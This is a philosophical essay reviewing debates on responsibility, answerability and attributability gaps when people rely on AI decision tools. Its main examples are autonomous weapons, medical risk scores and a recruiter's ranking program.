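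### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft made the decision.

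The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience may do things they could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for what such a weapon does to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails if the weapon really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders then no longer determine whom it attacks. The machine itself could be held responsible only if we could punish it, and nothing we did to it would count as punishment unless it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does.

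Unlike Matthias, Sparrow relies on the moral principle that in a just war, someone must be responsible for the decision to take each life, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He allows for accidents, but concludes that using a weapon is wrong if its nature makes it typically impossible to find anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow also considers whether a human should approve each attack. That would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. Even if they stay, a version of the problem remains. He describes software that combines a fighter pilot's radar data and shows her icons for friend and foe. She makes the final decision but depends on the software for her facts, and Sparrow leaves open whether we could still hold her responsible if an icon were wrong. The pilot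 is using a descriptive system, and her position is much like that of a doctor reading a risk score.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has treated several problems as one. They call the problem that concerned Matthias and Sparrow the culpability gap, in which harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, a crash involving an automated car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies and data from other drivers, without anyone involved having been able to foresee it.

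A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell her patient how the software reached the diagnosis. The public accountability gap is the equivalent in government, where officials owe citizens an explanation but much of their discretion has passed to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Some contractors that supplied American states with software for allocating welfare benefits could not or would not explain its mistakes.

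The active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes her product's effect on people's privacy is not her concern.

These distinctions make a single remedy less plausible. A more transparent program might help the doctor explain herself but do nothing for a patient who needs compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps can arise without machines that learn. A large bureaucracy can spread a decision over so many people that none of them is to blame. Political theorists have long called this the problem of many hands.

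None of the four gaps concerns whether a decision expresses the values of the person who made it. An official could fully explain a refusal of benefits and accept blame for it while disagreeing with the priorities built into the software.

### Negligence and recklessness

An obvious reply to Matthias is that people are often to blame for their own ignorance. A person is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that she should have noticed, and reckless if she notices it and goes ahead without good reason. *Artificial intelligence in health care* includes this in the conditions: loss of control excuses someone only if recklessness did not cause it, and ignorance only if negligence did not.

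Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that ordinary ideas about responsibility can deal with most of the supposed gaps. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini 2025) reports their view that a program's opacity is simply something people should consider before they use it. A doctor who knows that she cannot check a program's reasoning knows that she is taking a risk. Johannes Himmelreich argues similarly, according to *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon), that even if a commander cannot control whether a weapon does a particular harm, he controls the risk of that harm.

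Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend the reply to people who are nowhere near the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he could have decided earlier not to drive. Someone else can also be to blame, such as a person who sabotaged the car. In the same way, engineers who carelessly designed a self-driving car can be indirectly to blame for a crash. Nor can a company escape blame by arranging for a machine to do wrong on its behalf, since making the arrangement is itself blameworthy. Matthias has also turned to companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

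Those who believe in responsibility gaps already concede some of this. Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are to blame, and Matthias that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. The dispute is about harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care, which those who deny the gaps regard as an accident. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a driver whose wheel comes off although she drives responsibly and has her car checked regularly. She is blameless, and few people would say there was a responsibility gap. So if someone was careless we can blame that person, and otherwise there is nothing to blame anyone for.

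To resist this, a believer has to find a harm that fits neither description. The bombing in Sparrow's example is a good candidate because it is much more like a crime than like a loose wheel. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison an "anthropomorphic mistake". The bombing would be a crime if a human adult did it, but the machine is not a moral agent. It is better compared to a young child, whom no one would blame.

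Sparrow makes nearly the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Child soldiers have enough autonomy that their commanders do not control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do, and he thinks this is why armies of children are so terrifying. Still, most people would blame whoever sent the children to fight, which is indirect blame, so the example probably supports the deniers more than it supports Sparrow.

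The negligence reply is weaker when nobody knows what proper care would be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that there are standards of care for building bridges, but the dispute is about whether similar standards are possible for the makers and users of unpredictable software. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, raise a similar objection about medicine. As Giubilini reports it, a doctor who meets the accepted standard of care has done her duty only if that standard is adequate. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and software companies to take on joint responsibility for harms for which nobody would otherwise be responsible.

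The objection shows that it can be hard to tell whether anyone was negligent, but it doesn't show that no one was. Still, this distinction may be little comfort to a patient harmed before the profession has agreed on a standard.

### Whether gaps are new, and whether they matter

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, partly because he sees little new in the problem. According to Giubilini, Tigard argues that unaided human decisions can be opaque too. For example, implicit bias can affect a doctor's judgement without her noticing, and people still hold doctors responsible. Oimann and Tollon report that Tigard also sees responsibility as a set of flexible practices that go well beyond blame, which new technology may disrupt without creating a gap in responsibility.

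The comparison with bias works better for blame than for attributability. A doctor's unnoticed bias is her own and may reveal something about her, but a weighting inside a program did not come from her.

*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) makes the narrower claim that the responsibility gap is not new, because it reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions about how groups act.

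Simpson and Müller accept that there are gaps in responsibility but argue that these need not worry us. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain their reasoning, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. If a new technology reduces the total risk, and keeps the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible, society can also accept the occasional harm for which no one is to blame.

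Peter Königs doubts both that responsibility gaps exist and that they matter, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) counts him among the critics. He asks those who believe in the gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. On why they would be bad, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. Both are real problems, although a law that made companies pay regardless of fault would reduce them without making anyone blameworthy.

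The list of proposed gaps is still growing. Constantinescu argues that AI avatars which imitate real people and act on their behalf create a "proxy gap", because these people gain more control over the results only by giving up control over how the avatars achieve them. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible. He understands responsibility as answerability, and many people can owe an explanation for the same harm.

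Oimann and Tollon suggest that part of this disagreement is much older than AI. Some philosophers think that a person's capacities, such as her control over what she does, determine whether she is responsible, while others think that people's practices of holding one another responsible determine this. Oimann and Tollon found no one who believed in responsibility gaps and held the second view, which may be why more examples of unpredictable machines have done so little to end the dispute.

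### From blame to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and a gap defined this way cannot exist.

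The argument works only against that definition. Someone can say without contradiction that blame *seems* fitting but that no one deserves it. Matthias may need no more than this, since he complained that the usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer fit our sense of justice.

The positive proposal does not depend on the incoherence argument. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the real problem is machines that impose unacceptable risks. They speak of control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The drunk driver has a control gap. So does a self-driving car that exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable, and the acceptable level may be lower for a car than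 for a human driver. The people who design, build and regulate such machines have a duty to close these gaps.

This duty applies before anyone gets hurt, which is an advantage over asking whom to blame afterwards. The idea is harder to apply to software that only gives advice, because the software does not act. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also apply it to organisations. A hospital that had no way to notice when its software was wrong about some group of patients would have a control gap, whoever was to blame for the mistakes.

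Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes to repair the concept of a responsibility gap by splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not where it should be. This is more conciliatory than denying that gaps exist, because the term still applies to cases like a crash involving a dozen companies.

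### When a doctor makes the final decision

Giubilini discusses medical programs whose advice a doctor is free to reject. Suppose one of them misses a skin cancer and the doctor accepts the result. Giubilini argues that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on what we think doctors were responsible for before they had such programs.

Giubilini's answer draws on Kiener's account of two mishaps. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes neither. The difference is that drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, but nobody normally has an obligation to guard against breaking vases behind doors. According to Kiener, a person who causes a harm she had an obligation to prevent is answerable for it, even if she is not to blame.

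Doctors have an obligation to prevent harm to their patients, and this doctor contributed to the harm by relying on the program, so she is answerable for it. She may have an excellent answer, namely that the program is better at diagnosis than she is. If the patient or a court accepts that answer, she was still responsible, but she has met her responsibility by giving a satisfactory account.

Giubilini concludes that those who deny a responsibility gap in medicine are right only if responsibility means answerability, or accountability broad enough to include owing an explanation. Anyone who still sees a gap must think doctors owe patients more than the most accurate tool available, such as a guaranteed minimum standard of accuracy, and should say what that is.

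This clears up much of the dispute. But Giubilini more or less equates attributability with blameworthiness, which leaves out the important question of whether a decision can express a doctor's values even when she is blameless for it.

### A doctor who relies on an accredited tool

In a hypothetical case, a doctor uses a program that assesses photographs of moles. A regulator has accredited the program, trials show that it makes fewer mistakes than most doctors, and the medical profession advises using it. It recommends removing any mole with at least a 5% chance of being cancerous, but the screen shows only the recommendation. The doctor examines a man's mole, sees nothing unusual and takes a good photograph. The program puts the chance of cancer at 4% and advises leaving the mole alone, and the doctor follows that advice. A year later the man has advanced melanoma.

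As Matthias would say, the doctor could not have foreseen or controlled this error, but it was not surprising. If the estimates are reliable, about 4 in every 100 moles with that score are cancerous, and whoever set the threshold accepted that the program would miss them. Matthias thinks such figures are no use in deciding who is responsible, because a statistic cannot rule out an error in a particular case. But people can be to blame for imposing a risk even if they cannot know whom it will harm, as drunk drivers are.

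Blame therefore depends on whether the risk was justified. Removing 100 moles with a score of 4% would mean about 96 needless operations to catch 4 cancers. If it is reasonable to leave those moles alone, no one is to blame for the man's illness. Otherwise, the manufacturer or the regulator may be to blame, but probably not the doctor.

The deniers therefore handle this case better than Matthias does. They have more trouble if the program reached 4% because of several small lapses. Perhaps a tired pathologist mislabelled a few training images, the regulator tested the program on slightly too few photographs of dark skin, and the clinic's camera was due for replacement. Each lapse deserves a little blame at most, yet together they may kill a man, and it seems wrong to call his death simply an accident. But a screening programme run entirely on paper could fail in the same way, so the claim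 that responsibility gaps existed before algorithms seems easier to defend than the claim that there are none.

The doctor also remains answerable. If the man asks why she left the mole alone, she can say that she followed the best tool available, which would probably satisfy a disciplinary panel. But if he asks why a 4% chance of cancer did not justify removing it, she cannot give a reason of her own, because she never saw the figure or compared the two risks.

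Now suppose that a colleague received the same advice about an identical mole and also followed it. If asked, the first doctor would have said that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless operation, which is the ratio behind the 5% threshold. The colleague would have said 49 times, which gives a threshold of 2%, so by her own standards the mole should have been removed. Both doctors relied on the program reasonably, and neither is to blame. But the advice matched only the first doctor's priorities. This difference would remain even if both had carelessly skipped the training course and so might deserve blame.

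The difference also remains when no one falls ill. About 96 of every 100 patients with a score of 4% have a harmless mole, so no one will look for someone to blame in their cases. But when the colleague leaves their moles alone, she is still acting on a weighing of risks that she would reject if she saw it.

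## Whether a decision made with an algorithm is still the user's own

On Zeiser's view, the decision to leave those moles alone would be more the doctor's own if she knew how the program weighs the two risks and agreed with that weighting. Zeiser develops this view with the example of Susan, a recruiter at a large company who has a pile of applications for one job.

If Susan read all the applications herself, she would aim for a diverse staff with a balance of men and women, but would occasionally put team spirit or a specialist skill first. She likes signs of a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. A recruiter with other priorities might choose a different applicant. Susan's choice would therefore express her character as a recruiter, even though she makes it on her company's behalf, and she would be more than the decision's "friendly face".

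She doesn't have time for this, so she uses a program that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the most promising. She has a good general understanding of how it works, but she can't see, or easily change, how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how much a commitment to diversity counts. She follows its recommendation without really grasping which qualities decided it.

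### When an attributability gap arises

According to Zeiser, an attributability gap arises when, and only when, a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that the user has not endorsed as her own.

Zeiser doesn't say how to tell whether an influence is significant, but an invented example suggests a test. Suppose the program gives each applicant marks out of 10 for experience, skills and what they would add to the diversity of the staff. It then combines the marks with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, whereas Susan would have chosen 30%, 40% and 30%. Two applicants stand out, an industry veteran and a newcomer.

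| | Experience | Skills | Diversity | Total with the program's weights | Total with Susan's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Newcomer | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The program recommends the veteran, but Susan's own weights would have favoured the newcomer, so who gets the job depends on the weights. If a third applicant had scored 9, 8 and 8, no choice of weights could have put anyone above her, and Susan could have hired her without worrying about the program's priorities. On this test, the program's values have a significant influence if a reasonable recruiter might have chosen different weights that would have changed the result.

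Checking the program for errors would not reveal the gap, because every mark in the table may be accurate. Zeiser uses a distinction, drawn by the philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues, between disagreement about the facts and disagreement about how the facts bear on a decision. Susan and the program's designers agree that the veteran has more experience, but they disagree about how much that should count.

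### Agreement by accident

Suppose the designers happened to choose exactly the weights Susan would have chosen. The program recommends the newcomer and Susan hires her, as Susan would have done after a week of reading. Zeiser holds that even then, the decision expresses Susan's agency only if she had "actual insight" into what the program treats as valuable.

Zeiser doesn't argue for this at length, but a change to the example shows why. If the vendor later changes the weights to 60%, 30% and 10% without telling Susan, she goes on accepting the top name and starts hiring veterans, though her values haven't changed. If her values had been guiding her choices, her choices would have stayed the same. So her values weren't guiding her before the update either, and their match with the program's weights was a coincidence.

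This may be a little too strict. Susan might notice over several months that she approves of the people the program recommends, and keep using it for that reason. If she would drop the program once the hires got worse, her values have some influence over the hires as a group, though not over any one of them.

Zeiser allows for such cases by suggesting that ownership comes in degrees. How much a user owns a decision depends on how much she understands about the tool, how many value judgements she unknowingly leaves to it, and how well the values built into it match her own. Accidental agreement therefore contributes to ownership but is not enough by itself. The theory has no scale for combining these factors, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a recruiter who knows the tool's weights and half agrees with them owns her decision more than one who has never seen them but would agree entirely.

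In easier cases, we can still rank decisions by how far they are the user's own. If Susan uses the program to reduce 300 applications to 30 and then reads those 30 closely, her choice among them is largely her own, but the 270 rejections are not.

### Letting the user endorse the tool's values

One remedy is to show users which value judgements a tool makes, so that they can accept or reject them. Zeiser thinks a user needs a general picture of the tool's values when she starts using it, and may need more specific information about each recommendation. If Susan learns that experience counts for 60% and decides this is right for a senior post, she can adopt the weighting as her own and defend it to the newcomer. Zeiser values this ability to justify a decision partly as evidence that the decision is the user's own, since a person who can give the real reasons for a choice must have some grasp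 of the values behind it.

Some of a tool's assumptions hardly need checking. Doctors can assume, for example, that a cancer program is meant to help the patient recover. But how much suffering a treatment should be allowed to cause is more debatable, and near the end of life even the aim of treatment can be controversial. Current methods of explaining a program's output are also better at showing which information affected it than whether that information should have.

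The program that predicts which therapy clinicians would choose for a breast cancer patient is a particularly hard case. The doctor faces a normative question about what she ought to do for this patient, but the program's output is a statistical estimate based on what other doctors have done for similar patients. She might learn from an explanation that the size of the tumour raised the probability of a certain therapy but, as Zeiser points out, she would still not know what justifies choosing it.

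Suppose 70 of every 100 clinicians would give a certain elderly patient chemotherapy because they put survival first. The other 30 would choose a gentler treatment because they care more about how she spends her remaining time. The program reports 70% for chemotherapy. It would report the same figure if all 100 had the same priorities and 30 of them had not read the latest trial. A doctor who shares the minority's priorities therefore can't tell that the disagreement was about values, so she can neither endorse nor reject the majority's view. The figure is still useful evidence, because the 70 presumably had their reasons, but if she follows it as a recommendation, she acts on priorities she doesn't share.

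Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that access to a tool's reasons may not be enough to close Zeiser's gap, because the reasons often don't single out a best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't necessarily settle the choice.

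Kozlovski applies this to a program that recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another. If the program cites only the patient's age, the doctor learns one reason in that patient's favour but not why it outweighed the reasons favouring the other patient, so she cannot tell whether she agrees with the comparison. She may also accept the recommendation simply because it seems reasonable, even though the opposite recommendation would have seemed reasonable too. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, on whom Kozlovski draws, people shape who they are by committing to one option when the reasons don't settle the choice. On that view, a doctor who always lets the program choose in such cases loses some of her most personal decisions.

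One proposal is for tools to make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice, but Kozlovski warns that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common. It might be enough for the program to tell the user that the reasons didn't clearly favour one option. She could then decide for herself, or treat the recommendation as a coin toss, which she can endorse because she knows it is arbitrary.

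Endorsement also fails when the user understands the tool's values and disagrees with them. If Susan learns that experience counts for 60% and thinks that is far too high, she has a reason to reject the program's recommendation but still has hundreds of applications to rank.

### Adjusting the tool to the user

To address such disagreement, Zeiser proposes letting users change the weights. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall proposed something similar for medicine in 2019, to protect patients' freedom to choose treatment according to their own values. A patient who would give up some years of life to stay mobile could then see her treatments ranked accordingly. Zeiser is concerned with the values of whoever makes the decision. In medicine, that person's decision often reflects the patient's values anyway, because a good doctor tries to act on them, but Susan is not trying to act on the applicants'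 values.

Building widely shared values into a tool does not ensure that it applies the user's own, since two conscientious recruiters may still differ over how much experience matters. Zeiser draws on a classification of software assistants by the legal scholar Michal Gal. Some assistants carry out preferences the user has stated, others let her select preferences from a menu, and others predict her preferences from data about her. Zeiser favours the first two kinds because users then know which values the tool is applying.

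A program that predicted Susan's preferences from her past hires might match them closely, but if she didn't know it was doing so, the agreement would again be accidental. It might also copy habits she would disown, such as a bias towards graduates of her old university.

Zeiser says little about the limits of adjustment, but there seem to be at least two. One is that a user can change only what the designers have made adjustable. If the mark for skills comes from a model trained on past promotions, Susan can make that mark count for more or less, but she cannot change what the model treats as skill.

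Adjustment also requires a precision that people may not have. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions, and who has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give every consideration an exact weight and calculate the best response. He is criticising a proposal for controlling machines, but users of adjustable tools face the same difficulty. Few recruiters could say that diversity should count for 30% rather than 20%. Susan might do better to compare the rankings that different weights produce for a few applicants she knows well and keep the weights whose results she can defend.

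### Confining the tool to description

Designers could also try to keep value judgements out of the tool and leave them to the user. Susan's program might report that an applicant has nine years' experience and did well on a programming test, without ranking anyone. Zeiser thinks descriptive systems like this avoid many of the obvious gaps, because the user has to decide for herself what to do with the information.

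Descriptive systems do not avoid all of these problems, because developers' choices about targets, labels and errors also affect what the systems report. Zeiser argues that these choices affect whether a decision is the user's own, as well as how accurate the system is. How people handle evidence can reveal as much about them as their goals do. A careful doctor wants to be fairly sure before she rules out cancer, and she asks whether the evidence holds for patients like hers. When she relies on a program, other people have made some of these judgements for her.

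The people who developed an algorithm may have been less careful than the person using it. Zeiser mentions a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The programs made the most errors with darker-skinned women, largely because they were trained on unrepresentative photographs. A conscientious person who relied on such a program would be relying on other people's careless work.

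The gap is usually smaller than with a recommendation, because the user still weighs the risks herself. But it can be large if the system measures the wrong thing, as the hospital software did when it scored patients by expected spending.

### Reliance on experts and scientific studies

Hidden value judgements also affect decisions made without software. A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on trials whose designers chose which side effects to record and how much evidence to demand, and she rarely knows why they chose as they did. Juries rely on pathologists in much the same way, and ministers on economists. If such judgements make a decision less one's own, they do so in these cases too, and a theory on which none of these people own their decisions would be hard to believe.

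Zeiser accepts that relying on other people's findings and testimony is practically unavoidable, but argues that machine learning may pose additional problems. Developers make value judgements at several stages, and they sometimes use intuition instead of a formal method. Zeiser cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compares tasks such as choosing a model's features to a "dark art" that textbooks seldom explain.

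This reply is not very strong, because the pathologists who voted on the rat tumours had no formal method for settling their disagreement either. A software company could also document its choices better than many laboratories do.

A better reply, which Zeiser does not give, would be that the user can find out less about an algorithm's priorities than about a consultant's. A doctor can ask a consultant whether he would still operate on a patient who cared more about avoiding pain than about living longer. His answer will tell her something about his priorities, and she can compare it with a second consultant's. Susan cannot question her ranking program like this. She could question a chatbot, but Kozlovski notes that the reasoning a language model gives may not be what produced its answer.

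Even this reply does not sharply distinguish people from machines. If a headhunter sent Susan a name and refused to explain it, hiring that person would be no more her own decision than following the program. Zeiser can accept this because ownership comes in degrees. A doctor who relies on trials still owns much of her decision, and she would own more of it if she knew what the researchers had assumed. A drawback of this answer is that it makes attributability gaps common and much older than AI, as critics also say of responsibility gaps.

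### Choosing to trust a tool

Someone could also object that Susan's use of the program expresses her values. She may have chosen it because she distrusts her first impressions or thinks every applicant should face the same standard. If so, following its advice seems to express what she cares about, whether or not she knows the weights. Zeiser does not discuss this objection, so any reply is a reconstruction.

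The most natural reply is that Susan has made two decisions. Her decision to use the program is her own. The decision to hire the veteran over the newcomer rests on a strong preference for experience, which she does not share. In a passage Kozlovski quotes, Watson wrote that "to stand for something is to take a stand", which includes being ready to defend it. Susan is ready to defend using the program, but if the newcomer asks why experience counted for so much, she has no view of her own to defend.

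This reply does not work when someone chooses a tool because of the values it contains. Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford (2017), in *Responsibility for implicit bias*, describe a member of a hiring panel who uses a checklist of previously agreed criteria to limit the effect of her biases. The checklist constrains her when she decides, but she knew and accepted its contents, so the values in it are hers. Similarly, a recruiter who picks a program because it gives newcomers a chance expresses that preference whenever she follows its advice, while a recruiter who picks a program because it is the cheapest does not.

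A junior doctor might believe that doctors should set their own priorities aside and follow whatever an accredited program recommends. Following the program would then express her values very well. But she doesn't know how the program weighs risks, and she can't endorse a weighing she doesn't know. Only her decision to defer to the program is therefore attributable to her.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, reaches a similar conclusion about a recruiter whose program ranks applicants by how likely they are to be "high performers". The recruiter can override the ranking at any time, but the firm's old hiring records have already determined what counts as merit, and she accepts the ranking as evidence when it is only a proposal. Walton, who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, adds that trust becomes more rational as tools improve, so people feel less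 need to check them even where checking still matters. A user can therefore have good grounds to trust a tool without having judged what it should look for.

Walton says that the gap is one of answerability and calls the recruiter "attributable", meaning only that the firm can name her, which makes the decision traceable to her. This does not contradict Zeiser, but their requirements differ. Zeiser wants the person who decides to know and endorse the values behind the ranking, while Walton wants someone to have exercised judgement over those values and allows that an institution could do this.

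### Implicit bias and self-knowledge

Zeiser's argument seems to assume that Susan's unaided decisions would express values she recognises as her own. But people often misjudge themselves. She might sincerely favour diversity and still prefer applicants who share her accent. In that case, if she stopped using the program, she might only replace one set of unrecognised priorities with another.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with implicit biases, which are automatic, hard-to-control associations that people may not notice and may reject on reflection. Holroyd and colleagues describe a Professor P, who campaigns against racism and sexism and believes that she treats her students equally. Yet she is slightly less patient with Black students and judges their work slightly less favourably than equally good work by White students. It is unclear whether this behaviour expresses her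 values.

Zeiser's endorsement condition builds on what the philosopher Robin Zheng calls the "endorsement intuition". Biased behaviour is clearly attributable to someone who would endorse the bias if she knew about it, but not necessarily to someone who would reject it. By this test, Professor P's unfair marks are not clearly her own.

Zeiser's condition is stricter for tools than for biases, because it is not enough that Susan *would* endorse the program's weights if she saw them. Zeiser doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that a bias is already part of a person's psychology. Imagining how she would react to it helps us decide whether it belongs with her values or is more like a nervous tic. The program's weights come from outside her psychology, so Susan's approval would show only that they happen to match her values.

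Some philosophers think an attitude can belong to a person even if she would reject it. As Holroyd and colleagues report, Michael Brownstein argues that biased actions can reveal what someone cares about, because a person's cares may conflict and show in patterns of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* quotes Angela Smith's similar point that a person's "explicitly avowed beliefs do not settle the question" of what she treats as a reason. If Brownstein and Smith are right, the unfair marks may be Professor P's own.

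But this would not make the program's weights Susan's, because they do not come from anything she cares about, whether or not she avows it. Kozlovski discusses a recruiter called Herbert, who rejects an applicant called April on the advice of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it isn't. Kozlovski thinks it would be highly unfair to conclude that Herbert is racist. If Herbert's own bias had led him to reject April, Brownstein's view would give grounds for criticising his character. Endorsement therefore seems a better test for values that come from a tool than for those already in a person's mind.

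Levy, by contrast, argues that implicit biases do not reflect who a person is, because they do not change to fit her other attitudes even when she learns she has them. On his view, neither Professor P's marks nor Susan's hire expresses the values of the person who decided.

The objection is therefore right that people do not always own their unaided decisions. This weakens the case for taking the tool away, although it does not show that people own the decisions they make with it. A tool might even increase ownership. If Professor P chose the criteria herself and a program applied them consistently, her marks might reflect her egalitarian values better than they do now.

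Hidden values are also easier to study in software than in people. Zheng's *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore* describes an experiment in which White women showed more implicit racial bias when they expected to supervise a Black partner than when they expected to work under one. In another, participants showed more bias against Black faces pictured in an alley than against those pictured in a church. Because bias varies with the situation, it is very difficult to tell how much it affected a particular decision. A program with fixed weights is more predictable. Anyone with access to it can submit the same application twice, changing one detail, and see whether the ranking changes.

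Zheng recommends setting attributability aside in cases of implicit bias, partly because individual bias is hard to measure, and asking instead who should compensate the victims and change the policies. Zheng calls this accountability, but Holroyd and colleagues warn that the word then means a duty to put things right and does not imply that anyone deserves blame. Susan could have such a duty towards the newcomer even if the preference for experience was never hers.

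The preference may eventually become Susan's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in cognitive dissonance experiments invent reasons for what they have done and then tend to act on those reasons. After a year of following the program, Susan may believe that she has always put experience first, and hire accordingly even when the program is down. Unless the program's influence amounted to manipulation, those hires would be her own, since people can own values they did not choose to acquire. The hires she made in the first few months would not become her own in retrospect, because she did not yet have the preference they expressed.

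## Whether reasons and control make the human responsible

Zeiser treats owning a decision and having to justify it as separate matters, but the philosopher Angela Smith thinks they are the same. On her view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. A person is responsible for whatever reflects her judgements about what counts as a reason, because it makes sense to ask her to defend those judgements, and moral criticism always includes that demand. If Smith is right, the important question about someone who follows a program's advice is whether she has her own reasons to give for following it.

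### One kind of responsibility or three

Shoemaker's case for separate kinds of responsibility depends partly on attitudes that people cannot justify. In one of his examples, a serial killer's mother still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks she is not answerable for her love, because it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, but that it is still attributable to her, because it shows something deep about her. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, which lie in the life she and her son have shared. A woman who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel the same. But Smith admits that such examples cannot settle the dispute.

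Her stronger objection is that a trait can explain much of what someone does even when she isn't responsible for that trait. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder may stay at home because she is afraid of contamination, but people who know about the disorder don't call her a coward. Smith thinks this is because they don't regard her as answerable for the fear. The objection also applies to software. A program's hidden weights may explain a recruiter's hires as fully as a compulsion would, without giving anyone grounds to criticise the recruiter's priorities.

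Smith also denies that accountability is a separate kind of responsibility. Shoemaker imagines a husband, George, who misses his wife Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary. She is disappointed in him but does not seek to punish him. In a second story, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the two stories involve different kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks they differ in how serious George's failing is. Smith argues that if Martha lost her temper about the carnations, George would not become responsible in a new way, because nothing about him would have changed.

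Shoemaker has a better case in his later book. As Talbert reports, he argues that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are too impaired in moral judgement to be fairly criticised for judging badly, but can fully understand a demand to feel what they have done to someone. Anger at them can then be fitting even though disapproval of their judgement is not. It is hard to see how a theory that bases all responsibility on judgement could explain this.

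The dispute makes less difference to decisions made with software. Zeiser finds an attributability gap in cases like Susan's hiring of the veteran, where Smith's view implies that she has to answer for relying on the program but probably not for the weighting. On both views, the problem is that she has not judged for herself how much experience should count. Smith's view may be stricter in one respect, because under it people must also answer for omissions and habits of attention that reflect what they think important, so a recruiter who never wonders what her program rewards might have to answer for that.

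### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that a person needs access to a program's reasons, but their concern is accountability. They want someone to be accountable for each important decision, partly because people take more care when they may be blamed and partly because they think justice requires it. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, a woman who loses a job because of a biased program has been harmed by something people built and used, so it seems that she should be able to blame someone.

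Baum and colleagues doubt that the people who built or bought the program can usually be held responsible. The developers, the accrediting agency and the employer may all have been unable to foresee a particular biased result. Or the program may be the least biased that anyone could have built, in which case nobody did wrong by building or buying it. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision, so that there is at least a candidate for blame. Their main example shows why having a person decide is not enough.

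In the original version of Herbert's case, the recruiter rejects a Black woman called April on the advice of a biased but accredited program. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not directly responsible for discriminating against her. A person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description, and one action can have several descriptions. Someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect knows that she is flipping the switch but not that she is causing an explosion. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not indirectly responsible either, because his ignorance is not his fault.

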